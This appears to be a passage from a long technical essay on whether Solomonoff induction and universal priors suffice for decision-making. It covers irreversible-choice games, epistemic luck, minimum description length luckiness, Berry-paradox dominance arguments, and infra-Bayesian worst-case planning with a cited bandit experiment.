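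The argument about physics seems right, but it requires a good prior, and a universal prior isn't necessarily good. A natural choice of universal machine might provide a good one. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to find such a machine by studying how easily universal machines simulate one another. He hoped that moving repeatedly at random from machine to machine, with moves that need shorter translation programs more likely, would settle into a stable distribution. Leike and Hutter report that no such distribution exists.

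Averaging over all the machines doesn't avoid the choice either, because someone still has to choose the weights. For sequence prediction, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that a weighted mixture of the priors from all universal machines is another Solomonoff prior.

One could also require that the chosen machine and some ordinary reference machine each be able to run the other using a short translator. This would rule out the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, since its machine needs about m extra bits to run the ordinary one. It might not rule out the dogmatic prior. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary one with about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is 4 bits for ε = 1/9 and 20 bits for ε = 10^−6. For the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic one, the translator mainly has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, which may not take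 many bits if the policy is as simple as "always stay put". The test's result also depends on which reference machine is chosen beforehand.

Armstrong suggested that an ordinary, unmodified programming language such as C++ should avoid the problem. Another commenter also expected trouble only from a language designed to cause it. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that their instincts weren't a proof.

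## What kind of luck beats a prior

The winner of the irreversible-choice game has no method that others could copy. She might pick +1 in an environment that happens to reward it. What her win proves depends on the definition of beating a prior. Here, one player beats another in an environment if the first player's expected lead grows without limit.

### The order of the claims

In the irreversible-choice game, for every prior there is an environment and a rival who beats it there. Both the environment and the rival can depend on the prior. No single rival beats every prior in every environment. For example, the player who always picks +1 loses a dollar per round when y is −1.

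If one player picks +1 with probability p and another with probability q, the second player's expected lead changes by 2(q − p)·y dollars per round. When p and q differ, this amount is positive for one value of y and equally negative for the other, so each player is expected to beat the other for one value of y. This applies to the Solomonoff player too, which is lucky when its first move happens to fit y.

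A commenter on *does solomonoff always win* distinguished arguing that a decision theory does something stupid from arguing that no decision theory does better than all others in every environment. The irreversible choice supports only the second claim.

### No rival looks better in advance

By her own prior, a player who maximises her expected payoff can't expect to lose to anyone. Let w_e be the weight that her prior gives to environment e, and let V(π, e) be the expected total of policy π there. Her policy π* maximises Σ w_e V(π, e), so for any rival policy σ,

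Σ w_e [V(σ, e) − V(π*, e)] ≤ 0

The bracket is the rival's lead in environment e. The inequality means that if the rival leads in some environments, she trails in others by enough to cancel it out on average. (The totals must be finite, which a fixed number of rounds or a discount rate ensures.)

Suppose a player gives y = +1 a probability of 70% and therefore picks +1. By her prior, a rival who picks −1 has a 70% chance of finishing $2,000 behind her over 1,000 paying rounds and a 30% chance of finishing $2,000 ahead, so she expects the rival to finish $800 behind. If y is −1, she learns from the first payoff that the rival chose better, but she could not have known it before then. A rival with the opposite prior does the same calculation and expects to finish $800 ahead.

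In the forecasting game, a similar argument limits how likely the player thinks a large lead is. If she forecasts with P and the rival with ν, the rival's lead after the string x is log₂(ν(x)/P(x)) bits. The average of the ratio under P, over all strings of a given length, is

Σ P(x) × ν(x)/P(x) = Σ ν(x) = 1

A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 reaches 2^k with probability at most 2^−k. So the player gives any particular rival at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of being 10 bits ahead at that point, and at most about a 1 in a million chance of being 20 bits ahead.

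Statisticians have a version of this result for regret. *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (2022) averages a predictor's regret over the possible sources of the data, with weights π, and shows that the mixture of those sources with the same weights has the lowest average regret.

None of this helps anyone choose between priors, since every prior ranks its own policy first. cousin_it noted that computer scientists judge algorithms by their average or worst case, and suggested that if the Solomonoff player can't win every game, the next best thing would be to win on a weighted average of games. But by the inequality above, the winner would depend on the weights, which someone would have to choose.

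### What a bit of luck is worth

Suppose a rival's program contains an n-bit guess about the sequence. The guess makes the program about n bits longer, so it multiplies the rival's weight by about 2^−n. The log-score bound then limits the rival's lead to about n bits plus a constant for the rest of the program.

In the money game, a player who starts with $1 and bets everything on a guess of all n fair coin flips has a 2^−n chance of ending with 2^n dollars and otherwise ends with nothing. The bet is fair because she ends with $1 on average, the same as if she hadn't bet.

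In the irreversible-choice game, how far ahead a rival gets has little to do with how much luck it needs. The table shows how far ahead a rival can get with one bit of luck, omitting constants. The first three rows are upper limits.

| Game | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Money at even odds | twice the money | twice the money |
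| Fixed stake, against multiplicative weights with the best η | 59 fewer mistakes | 589 fewer mistakes |
| Irreversible choice, against a player who flips a fair coin | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

In *Lucky Ockham*, a talk on priors and simplicity, Grünwald points out that the prior's penalty appears in the bounds for both kinds of forecasting, but under a square root when a forecast is scored only as right or wrong. In the third game, therefore, 80 bits of luck allow only twice the lead that 20 bits do.

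The player who is 70% sure that y is +1 expects to win $0.40 per round without knowing y and $1 per round if she knows it. She should therefore pay up to $600 to learn y before a game of 1,000 paying rounds, and up to $600,000 before a game of a million. Learning y would give her only about 0.88 bits of information on average, and it would improve her expected score in the forecasting game by the same amount.

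A different prior can give some guesses more weight, but not many, because the weights can't add up to more than one. If 1,024 predictors have equal weights, each has a weight of at most 1/1,024, which corresponds to 10 bits. At most 32 of them could have a weight of 1/32, which corresponds to 5 bits. Grünwald uses this kind of counting to argue against the view that simplicity is arbitrary because a prior can make any hypothesis simple. A prior can favour any particular curve, but it can't make the whole set of second-degree polynomials simpler than the set of first-degree ones unless some other prior beats it everywhere.

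### Luck or knowledge?

In the comments on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai cited his busy beaver game as a case where a human does better than AIXI. A critic objected that the human starts in an "epistemically advantaged position", because she knows what kind of sequence the game uses and AIXI doesn't. The critic expected AIXI to beat her across the space of possible worlds.

Dai replied that the usual case for AIXI, which assumes a computable environment, already covers computable rivals with such an advantage. His game was meant to refute the extension of that claim to uncomputable environments. As a point of logic the reply is sound: a claim about all computable rivals includes the well-informed ones. ("Always 0" in the bit-guessing game refutes the extended claim even if the busy beaver game doesn't.)

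The critic also argued that a player can improve in one universe only by getting worse in similar ones. A player might see a long run of 1s with a few 0s and conclude that the busy beaver numbers set the positions of the 0s, when the next 0 was due at some other gigantic number minus a telephone number. Dai proposed adding a rule to AIXI to give the busy beaver numbers some weight when no short program explained a series of growing numbers. He first wrote that this would "surely" be an improvement over all possible uncomputable universes, then withdrew the word "surely".

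For forecasting, the critic's trade-off exists but is tiny. Suppose a player gives Dai's busy beaver sequence a weight of 1/1,024 and gives M the rest. This mixture gives every string at least 1,023/1,024 of the probability that M gives it, so its loss exceeds M's by at most about 0.0014 bits, whatever the telephone number. If the busy beaver sequence does occur, the mixture loses at most 10 bits in total, while M's loss grows without limit.

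The change also does little harm in Dai's betting game, where the modified player can fall behind the original by at most one unit. As long as the busy beaver rule has been right, the modified player catches every 0 that the rule predicts, and it wrongly bets on 0 only where the original player would. The rule's first wrong prediction eliminates it, and from then on the two players bet identically. No such limit on the loss holds for an irreversible choice, since a small change in the weights might reverse the first move.

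One way to separate luck from knowledge is to give both players the same evidence. Suppose the human knows the rule for a computable sequence because she read it in a manual. If the Solomonoff player is also given the manual, its mixture contains a program that follows the manual's instructions, which limits the human's lead again.

This works less well for the irreversible choice. A manual might state the value of y before the first move, but an environment with a false manual is about as easy to program as one with a true manual. A player who has checked many such manuals has a reason to trust this one, but a player who has never seen a manual before has to guess whether it is true instead of guessing y directly.

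### Learned and evolved assumptions

People start with assumptions, so it is unclear how much of their success would count as luck. Learned assumptions are easier to account for because they rest on earlier observations, which a fair comparison would also give to the Solomonoff player.

To see how assumptions can evolve, imagine 1,000 players who face the irreversible choice with the same y. Half are disposed to pick +1 and half to pick −1, and only those who make money have children. The founders who succeed are lucky. Their children inherit the disposition and also choose correctly, without having observed anything. But this is no coincidence, because the 500 founders with the wrong disposition had no children. A Solomonoff player who had watched the founders would have learned y too.

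If a coin flip sets a new y for each generation, the inherited choice is right only half the time. So an evolved assumption succeeds by luck only where the present environment differs from the one that shaped it.

In his post, Dai raised this question about philosophy, in which he thought people had made more progress than one would expect. The ability to do philosophy seems to have had no survival value for foragers or farmers. He suggested three possible explanations: almost all possible minds have the ability, it is a side effect of something else that evolution selected for, or it is "dumb luck". He didn't know how to tell which was right. *Frequentist Magic vs. Bayesian Magic* similarly asks whether the universal prior is really the prior that people have or only a handy approximation to it, and why the universe looks like a giant computer.

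### Epistemic luck

Philosophers use the term "epistemic luck" for various ways a belief can be true by accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives the example of a card player who correctly guesses that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts. Nearly all philosophers agree that he didn't know it.

On Duncan Pritchard's account, a true belief is lucky in this sense if it is false in nearly all nearby possible worlds where the person forms it in the same way. If a random draw sets the code in the 20-digit lock game, a player who guesses it is lucky by this standard. The irreversible choice is less clear. If a coin flip sets y, the player's guess is wrong in only about half of the nearby worlds. If a law of nature fixes y, there may be no nearby world where her guess is wrong, so it wouldn't count as lucky, even though she had no evidence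 for it.

Steglich-Petersen, in *Does luck exclude knowledge or certainty?*, proposes that luck depends on whether the person was in a position to know that the event would occur. This account fits the lucky player better, since she wasn't in a position to know y before she moved, regardless of whether a coin or a law of nature set it.

The philosopher Mylan Engel's distinction between being lucky to have evidence and being lucky to be right given that evidence bears on the dispute between Dai and his critic. A bank teller who happens to look up just as a robber's mask slips is lucky to see his face, but given what she saw, it is no accident that she identifies him correctly, so she knows who he is. A human who happened to learn the rule of a game from a reliable source would be lucky in the same way, while one who simply assumed the rule would be like the card player.

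Even a player with good evidence needs assumptions about how to use it, and she may have acquired those by chance. In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) imagines a scholar who tosses a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford. He goes to Oxford and comes to accept a philosophical distinction that he would have rejected at Harvard on the same evidence. The forum post *Epistemic Luck* reports that people's feelings about decision theory correlate with whether they live in Berkeley or Oxford.

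Elga thinks the scholar's response should depend on how the university influenced him. If both universities teach the same standards of reasoning, but students apply them too leniently to the arguments of local experts, he should become less confident, as should a pilot at high altitude who learns that lack of oxygen may have spoiled her fuel calculations. If the universities teach different standards and he applies his own correctly, Elga sees no special reason for him to doubt his conclusion. Elga argues that if nobody could reasonably stand by such a judgement, no reasonable person could ever learn that a coin toss had shaped hers, which is absurd.

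Two players whose priors come from different universal machines are in the second situation. Suppose a coin toss chose their machines, and one of them is now 90% sure that y is +1. If her prior treats the coin as irrelevant to y, learning about the toss doesn't change her belief. Under Elga's argument she could keep that belief, but keeping it doesn't make her more likely to win. If the coin chose between a machine that favours +1 and one that favours −1, an observer who knew only that would give her even odds of winning.

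### Luckiness in statistics

The word also has a technical meaning in the theory of minimum description length, which goes back to the work of the information theorist Jorma Rissanen in 1978. As de Rooij (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Model Selection*, explains, the basic method chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L_H(D)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to specify H, and L_H(D) is the number needed to specify the data D with the help of H. Someone has to decide which hypotheses get the short descriptions. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe a general way to express such preferences, a "luckiness function" that gives each hypothesis a nonnegative weight. Unlike the probabilities in a prior, these weights don't have to add up to one.

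Grünwald argues that such weights need not express beliefs. A forecaster can favour some hypotheses because she will do much better if one of them predicts well and hardly any worse if none does. Suppose she has 1,024 forecasting rules and splits half the total weight equally among four favourites. Compared with weighting all the rules equally, the penalty for each favourite falls from 10 bits to 3, and the penalty for every other rule rises only to about 11. She saves 7 bits if she is lucky and loses about one if she isn't, and the bound holds in both cases.

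*Normalized Maximum Likelihood with Luckiness for Multivariate Normal Distributions* (2017) measures performance by a "tilted regret", which makes allowance for luckiness. For a forecaster who uses P and a rival who uses ν, with luckiness v(ν), it is

log [ν(x) v(ν)/P(x)]

If we set v(ν) to the rival's weight w_ν in the Solomonoff prior, dominance means the ratio for M is at most 1. So M's tilted regret is at most zero for every rival and every sequence.

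This suggests a modest defence of preferring short programs. De Rooij argues that people can learn the truth from limited data only if it is simple or has a simple approximation, and this doesn't assume that the truth is probably simple. In the forecasting game, a player can likewise use the weights as a strategy without believing them, because the guarantee doesn't depend on that belief.

For the irreversible choice, the player has to use the weights as beliefs. If she picks +1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, she expects to gain $0.80 per round if y is +1 and to lose $0.80 per round if y is −1. She can't do much better when lucky without also doing noticeably worse when unlucky.

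### Doesn't someone always win the lottery?

The result may seem trivial, because if enough rivals make different guesses, one of them will be right. Similarly, someone wins a lottery with a million tickets, and nobody concludes that the other players should have picked the winning number. Beating the Solomonoff player therefore doesn't show that the lucky player was wiser. As the calculation with the 70% prior shows, a player may have had every reason to choose the number that lost.

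But Yudkowsky's 2009 claim covered every computable rival, including lottery winners. The claim was not unreasonable, since it is a theorem in the forecasting game, where the mixture in effect holds a small share in every ticket. Its failure elsewhere is therefore informative. The lottery in the irreversible-choice game is also unusually small, with only two tickets.

A related objection is that the result merely repeats the "no free lunch" theorems, which roughly show that all learning methods do equally well on average if every problem counts equally. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) respond that the interesting problems have structure, so a general preference for simplicity can succeed on all of them. That response doesn't help with the irreversible choice, because its two environments are equally structured, and on a machine that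 gives them programs of equal length, a preference for simplicity gives the player no reason to pick either number.

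## Whether universal induction is enough for making decisions

The games so far bear on a broader claim, that a reasoner with the Solomonoff prior needs nothing better for making decisions. Yudkowsky never set out the case step by step, but his messages in Dai's 2009 thread suggest four premises:

1. Every computable way of reasoning about the data has some weight in M.
2. No computable reasoner can therefore out-predict M by more than a constant.
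3. Good predictions lead to good decisions, unless the environment is hostile.
4. Hostile environments are rare enough to ignore.

The proof for the forecasting game supports the first two premises, as long as a "way of reasoning" means a computable rule for assigning probabilities. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* similarly argues that the universal prior is provably as good as the true prior if a program can compute the true one, and that it accounts for "maximal ignorance" because it dominates every other prior in its class. Both arguments concern prediction, and extending them to decisions depends on the other two premises.

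### From good forecasts to good decisions

Yudkowsky thought accurate beliefs ultimately matter because they help people act well. But he also thought beliefs were simpler than decisions, so he put more trust in a proof that derived good decisions from accurate beliefs. He challenged Dai to describe a problem in which a computable method decides far better than M without predicting far better.

Under the right conditions, it is easy to prove that accurate forecasts lead to good decisions. Suppose the next bit is 1 with true probability p, the player believes the probability is q, and every move pays between $0 and $1. Replacing p with q changes the expected payoff of any move by at most |p − q|. The player can overrate the move she chooses by that much and underrate the best move by that much, so her expected loss compared with the best move is at most 2|p − q| dollars, or two cents if her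 forecast is off by one percentage point. When a computable process generates the data, M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, so the loss per round shrinks to zero.

The proof works only if there are true probabilities for the forecasts to approach. On the hostile sequence, M's forecasts approach 50:50, but the actual bit is always the one the player didn't call. Payoffs must also be bounded. If the stakes double every round while the forecasting error shrinks like 1/t, the possible loss keeps growing. Finally, each move must affect only the current round.

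The irreversible choice and the button that an agent with a dogmatic prior never presses both break this last condition, though neither environment is hostile. The player facing the irreversible choice loses only one bit as a forecaster, and the agent that avoids the button correctly predicts every reward it receives. The exception for hostile environments is therefore too narrow.

A defender could restrict the premise to repeated decisions with limited stakes and reversible mistakes. Many everyday decisions are like that, and Yudkowsky's argument is strong for them. But it would give no guarantee to someone deciding whether to have a risky operation.

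### By what measure are hostile environments rare?

The Solomonoff prior M assigns low probability to hostile environments. It gives each bit of the hostile sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first 20 bits a probability of at most about one in a million. But this figure comes from M, so a player who uses it to justify relying on M is reasoning in a circle.

If fair coin flips produce the bits, every player has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong 20 times in a row. But the probability that the flips produce a computable, and therefore predictable, sequence is zero, and the Solomonoff player does no better on average than "always 0".

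The choice of measure also matters when comparing search methods. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) considers methods that look for the best value of an unknown function. If every function is equally likely, all methods do equally well on average. Under the universal distribution, which favours simple functions, some methods do better than others, though not necessarily by much.

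One can also compare sets of sequences without probabilities. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) considers any rule for guessing the next bit, computable or not. If the rule eventually stops making mistakes on a sequence, then a finite opening and the rule's guesses determine the whole sequence. There are only countably many finite openings, so the rule eventually stops making mistakes on only countably many sequences and keeps making them on uncountably many.

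Belot then relaxes the requirement, so that the rule may keep making mistakes as long as the fraction of rounds with mistakes shrinks toward zero. Any rule now succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but they still form a meagre set. This can be explained with a game in which two players take turns adding a finite block of bits to a growing sequence. The first player wins if the finished sequence belongs to a given set, and the second wins if it doesn't. The set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always wins. Here the set contains the sequences on which the rule succeeds. If the sequence is L bits long at the start of the second player's turn, she adds L bits that the rule guesses wrongly. After each of her turns, at least half of the rule's guesses so far are wrong, so the rule fails on the finished sequence.

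By this standard, success is rare for every method. But sequences that stay bad for a rule forever are rare too, because the second person could instead add long blocks that the rule guesses correctly. On a typical sequence in this sense, the Solomonoff player and "always 0" repeatedly overtake each other, by larger and larger margins. The standard can also completely contradict probability. With probability one, a fair coin produces a sequence whose share of 0s settles at one half, yet these sequences form a meagre set.

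Belot also shows that no guesser is best. We can improve the Solomonoff player by building a new player that handles the old one's hostile sequence. When the new player has made an even number of mistakes, it follows the old player, and when the number is odd, it follows the hostile sequence. It makes one mistake on the hostile sequence and none after that. It also eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence where the old player does, but it has a hostile sequence of its own.

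### The Berry-paradox argument

cousin_it thought that an argument of Dai's made it futile to look for the prior over all of mathematics that Yudkowsky's claim of rarity needed.

The argument adapts Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in fewer than twelve words" seems to define that integer in eleven words. Dai replaces definability with probability. Let P be any prior over the whole numbers, and let 3^^^3 be a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. At most 3^^^3 numbers can have a probability of 1/3^^^3 or more, so some number has less. The first such number, x, has a short description, "the first number to which P gives less than 1/3^^^3". A prior that favours everything with a short description should give x a far higher probability than P does.

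If P is computable, a program can find x by checking the numbers in order, with some care about rounding. The Solomonoff prior therefore gives x much more probability than P does. The corresponding number for the Solomonoff prior has a short mathematical description but no short program. No program can find it by the same search, because programs can approximate the prior's probabilities only from below, so a number that seems to have too little probability may turn out to have more.

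Abram Demski suggested that x might not be well defined, because its description seemed to refer to every level of a hierarchy of languages. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a sufficiently rich language can't define truth for its own sentences, so defining it requires a richer language, which in turn requires a still richer one, and so on. Dai replied that x is well defined for any particular well-defined P, and that the problem arises only if one talks about all well-defined priors at once.

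Demski also asked whether the argument depended on treating description length as the only guide to probability. Dai's second version avoids this by using dominance. For each n, let x_n be the first object to which P gives less than 1/3^^^n. Define a new prior P′ that gives x_n a probability of 1/3^n and gives every other object c times what P gives it. The constant c makes the total equal one. (If one object is x_n for several values of n, we use the smallest.)

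For n = 2, P gives x_2 a probability of less than 1 in 7.6 trillion. Unless x_2 is the same object as x_1, P′ gives it a probability of 1/9, which is at least 847 billion times as high. The ratio of P′(x_n) to P(x_n) grows without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate P′ for any constant. If a language on some level of Tarski's hierarchy can define P, a language at most one level higher can define P′. Therefore, no definable prior can dominate all other definable priors.

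The P′ built from M isn't in M's mixture, so M still dominates everything in that mixture. As a further defence, Demski took Yudkowsky to mean that a proposed replacement can't really dominate M, since people will have to approximate any prior by computation, and that it can only add requirements, such as being able to recognise a halting oracle. Dai wondered whether Yudkowsky's reply simply made the situation acceptable. In 2011 Dai admitted that he didn't really understand what his own argument showed, though it seemed related to the fact that no formal language can define mathematical truth.

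cousin_it's word "futile" seems too strong. To say that something is rare, one needs a measure, but it doesn't have to dominate every other measure. A defender can also reply that the critics have no prior over all of mathematics either, so they can't show that hostile environments are common. That is a fair reply to anyone who predicts that the Solomonoff player will usually do badly. It doesn't support the fourth premise, which makes a positive claim about rarity. Dai preferred to keep his intuition that the universe might be uncomputable until someone found a better argument.

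### Two objections that don't depend on games

Another objection starts from the fact that no program can compute M. As Sterkenburg reports, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this leaves defenders with a dilemma. When critics complain that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine, defenders answer that different Solomonoff priors eventually agree. They also answer the complaint that nobody can compute M by saying that programs can approximate it. But the approximations need not agree, Neth argues, so the second answer undermines the first.

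Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so anything with positive probability under one has positive probability under the other. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, each then gives probability one to their forecasts converging, though there may be exceptional sequences on which they don't. But Putnam's argument shows that for every computable prior, there is a computable sequence on which it never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero. Another computable prior may fail in this way on a different sequence.

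Seeing the same evidence can drive two forecasters apart. Suppose one is certain that the bits come from a fair coin, while another gives probability one half to that and one half to "every bit is 1". After ten 1s, the first still gives another 1 a probability of 50%, while the second gives it 99.95%, and more 1s widen the gap. Neth cites a more general result by Nielsen and Stewart. If one forecaster gives some probability to an event that another rules out, she must also give some probability to shared evidence driving them as far apart as possible.

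Defenders could accept only approximations that rule out the same things, but these would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences, and the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. Defenders could also say that their real beliefs are given by M and that they use the approximations only to report them. Neth doubts that anything physical can hold an uncomputable prior. This dispute hardly matters for decisions, because the player uses the approximation to choose moves. On the sequence that is its blind spot, the approximation loses at least one bit per round, while the program that prints that sequence loses nothing. The second premise is therefore false of any player that someone could build.

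Sterkenburg goes further and concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. Defenders can present M as the best compromise between Putnam's two requirements, since it finds every computable pattern and comes close to being computable. Sterkenburg answers that one could equally call it unsatisfactory on both counts. If a method doesn't have to be computable, he sees no reason to prefer M to a plain mixture of all computable predictors, whose probabilities always sum to one. That mixture also rests on the more natural assumption that a computable process generates the data.

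Solomonoff had already offered an answer in 1997, when he called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction. A standard can be useful even if nobody meets it. Philosophers who study ideal rationality similarly argue that people can try to get closer to norms they will never fully satisfy. A program can likewise get closer to M by running more candidate programs for longer.

Sterkenburg objects that this advice is nearly empty. Any computable method counts as an approximation to M for some choice of universal machine and time limit, and the advice gives no way to tell which approximation will do better in the time available. The only guidance left is to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks it is more useful to study the assumptions that every real method makes.

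He applies this to a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues of neural networks with random settings. The networks were more likely to compute functions that a standard compression method could describe briefly. Mingard and colleagues saw a similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks it shows a preference for one kind of simplicity, which will suit only some data.

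This seems right as practical advice, but the forecasting theorem still holds for mixtures that people can compute. A forecaster who lists 1,000 computable rivals and weights them equally will never be more than 10 bits behind any of them. This guarantee is not universal, since it covers only the rivals on her list, but she can use it.

### Planning for the worst case

If nobody can justify the claim that bad environments are rare, a player might plan for them instead. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory for doing this, called infra-Bayesianism. It assumes that the world may be too complicated for any of a player's hypotheses to describe exactly. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

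In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. "Every even-numbered bit is 0" is such a hypothesis if it contains every distribution with that property and says nothing about the odd-numbered bits. The player gives each set C_i a weight w_i and chooses the plan π with the highest value of

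Σ w_i × min E_μ[payoff of π]

where the minimum runs over the distributions μ in C_i. She averages over hypotheses as a Bayesian would, but assumes the worst within each one.

Suppose a player in the fixed-stake game is sure that the even-numbered bits are 0. She calls 0 in even rounds and flips a coin in odd ones. As long as the environment can't see her flips, she expects to win $500 over 1,000 rounds, whatever the odd bits are. Now suppose every odd bit is the opposite of the Solomonoff player's guess. That player still learns the even bits, because M includes a predictor that predicts 0 for them and treats the odd bits as coin flips. But it wins about $500 in the even rounds and loses $500 in the odd ones. M predicts the partial pattern well, so the difference comes from how the two players choose their moves.

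Infra-Bayesian updating has to account for outcomes that didn't happen, which ordinary Bayesian updating ignores. Kosoy's example on AXRP is a game with a reliable predictor who flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $1 million only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. Before the flip, planning to pay is worth $499,950 on average. Once she sees heads, ordinary updating discards the tails branch, so paying looks like a loss of $100. The infra-Bayesian rule attaches a constant to each distribution to record what the plan earns in branches that didn't happen, so she still pays.

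The theory doesn't remove the need for assumptions. If a player's only hypothesis contains every possible environment, it includes one that pays nothing whatever she does, so all her plans have the same worst case. She has to leave some environments out, much as a Bayesian has to choose a prior. Kosoy said on AXRP that guarantees in learning theory usually assume reversible environments. In the irreversible-choice game, a player who plans for the worst case flips a coin. On average she doesn't lose money, but she falls a dollar per round behind the lucky player.

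### What caution costs

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues tested a small working version of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. They argue that environments often contain people or programs that anticipate what an agent will do, as human drivers do with an autonomous car. If so, environments that react to a player's method may be less unusual than Yudkowsky supposed, though an environment can react to a player without opposing her.

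They first checked that the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian when its set contains only one distribution. They then gave it a choice between two slot machines. The first pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, and the agent doesn't know how. It always chooses the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least $0.40 per round. Its regret is at most $0.30 per round, compared with $0.50 for an agent that always chooses the first.

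A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also choose the second arm. The Bayesian agents that did worse had put all their belief on one corner of the range. The infra-Bayesian agent never switches to the first arm, even if that arm keeps giving higher rewards. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive. But if there is no adversary, the agent ignores useful evidence forever.

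Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box with $10 if it expects the agent to take only that box. A transparent box always contains $1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average, and taking both earns 11 − 10α. The agent correctly switched from taking both boxes to taking only the opaque one when α passed 0.55. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy beforehand, so the test covered its decision rule but not its ability to learn.

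The most informative experiment involved a trap. One arm paid $1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the arm that paid more often also had a small chance of costing the agent $1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probabilities to "safe" and "risky", while each Bayesian agent started with a definite probability that the world was risky. The table shows the results for agents that always chose what looked best.

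| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% sure of risk | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% sure of risk | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% sure of risk | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2. With the right prior, a Bayesian did just as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment therefore shows how much a badly wrong prior can increase regret, more than it shows a general weakness of Bayesian decisions.

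The figures are consistent with games of 100 rounds in which the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. In such games, a median regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull of that arm. In the safe worlds, a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. A Bayesian who knew which arm was which would avoid the higher-reward arm only if she gave the risky world a probability above 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids it even when only 1% of worlds are risky.

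The catastrophe causes a large loss, but it doesn't end the game or change later choices, so the experiment doesn't test irreversible mistakes. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, and that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### When the average case is as bad as the worst

Cole Wyeth has asked whether one could justify pessimism without giving up the universal distribution. His idea starts from the theorem that if an algorithm's inputs come from the universal distribution, its average running time is within a constant factor of its worst-case running time.

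If an algorithm always halts, a short program can run it on every input of length n and print the input that takes longest. Given n, that input therefore has a description of some fixed length c, and the universal distribution gives it a probability of at least about 2^−c. The average running time is then at least about 2^−c times the worst. The constant can matter a great deal in practice, because if c is 30, the average could be a billion times smaller than the worst case.

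*Average-Case Complexity* proves a related result, due to Leonid Levin, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, about algorithms that answer yes-or-no questions. Suppose a fast algorithm for some decidable problem gives wrong answers with a total probability of at most 1/n³ on inputs of length n. ("Fast" means that its running time is at most a fixed power of n.) Then it makes mistakes on only finitely many inputs:

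1. Any input with a wrong answer has a probability of at most 1/n³. Its shortest description therefore has at least 3 log₂ n bits.
2. A program can find the first such input of length n by comparing the algorithm's answers with the correct ones, which it can compute because the problem is decidable. This describes the input in about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant.
3. For large n, the second number is smaller than the first, so no such input can exist.

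For n = 1,000,000, the two numbers are about 60 and 29, before adding the constant. A fast algorithm can store the finitely many exceptions in a table, so the problem is easy in the worst case too. The proof picks out "the first input that fails", much as Dai picks out the first object with too little probability.

Wyeth suggested that the same effect might explain why planning for the worst case seems sensible under deep uncertainty, and might even justify a form of infra-Bayesianism for reasoners with limited computing power. He thought it might also explain why randomised algorithms work well, since mixing deterministic methods makes the worst case less bad. In his notes, he mostly proved a rough version for computable planners that start out pessimistic and later treat the environment as random. He then set the project aside and invited others to finish it.

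The idea does challenge the fourth premise. A computable player's hostile sequence is also computable, so it has a fixed positive weight in M, however long the game lasts. But if the player's program is 10 kilobytes long, that weight may be only about 2^−80,000.

The fixed-stake game also has a friendly sequence, in which every bit matches the player's guess. Its program is about as short as the hostile one's, so the two have similar weights and their effects on the player's average winnings roughly cancel. Running times don't cancel this way, because no input can take negative time to offset a slow one. Wyeth's argument would justify pessimism about decisions only if the payoffs had a similar imbalance, such as losses that can grow much larger than any gain. Without this imbalance, a pessimistic player gives up winnings in friendly environments to protect herself from hostile ones that are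 no more likely.
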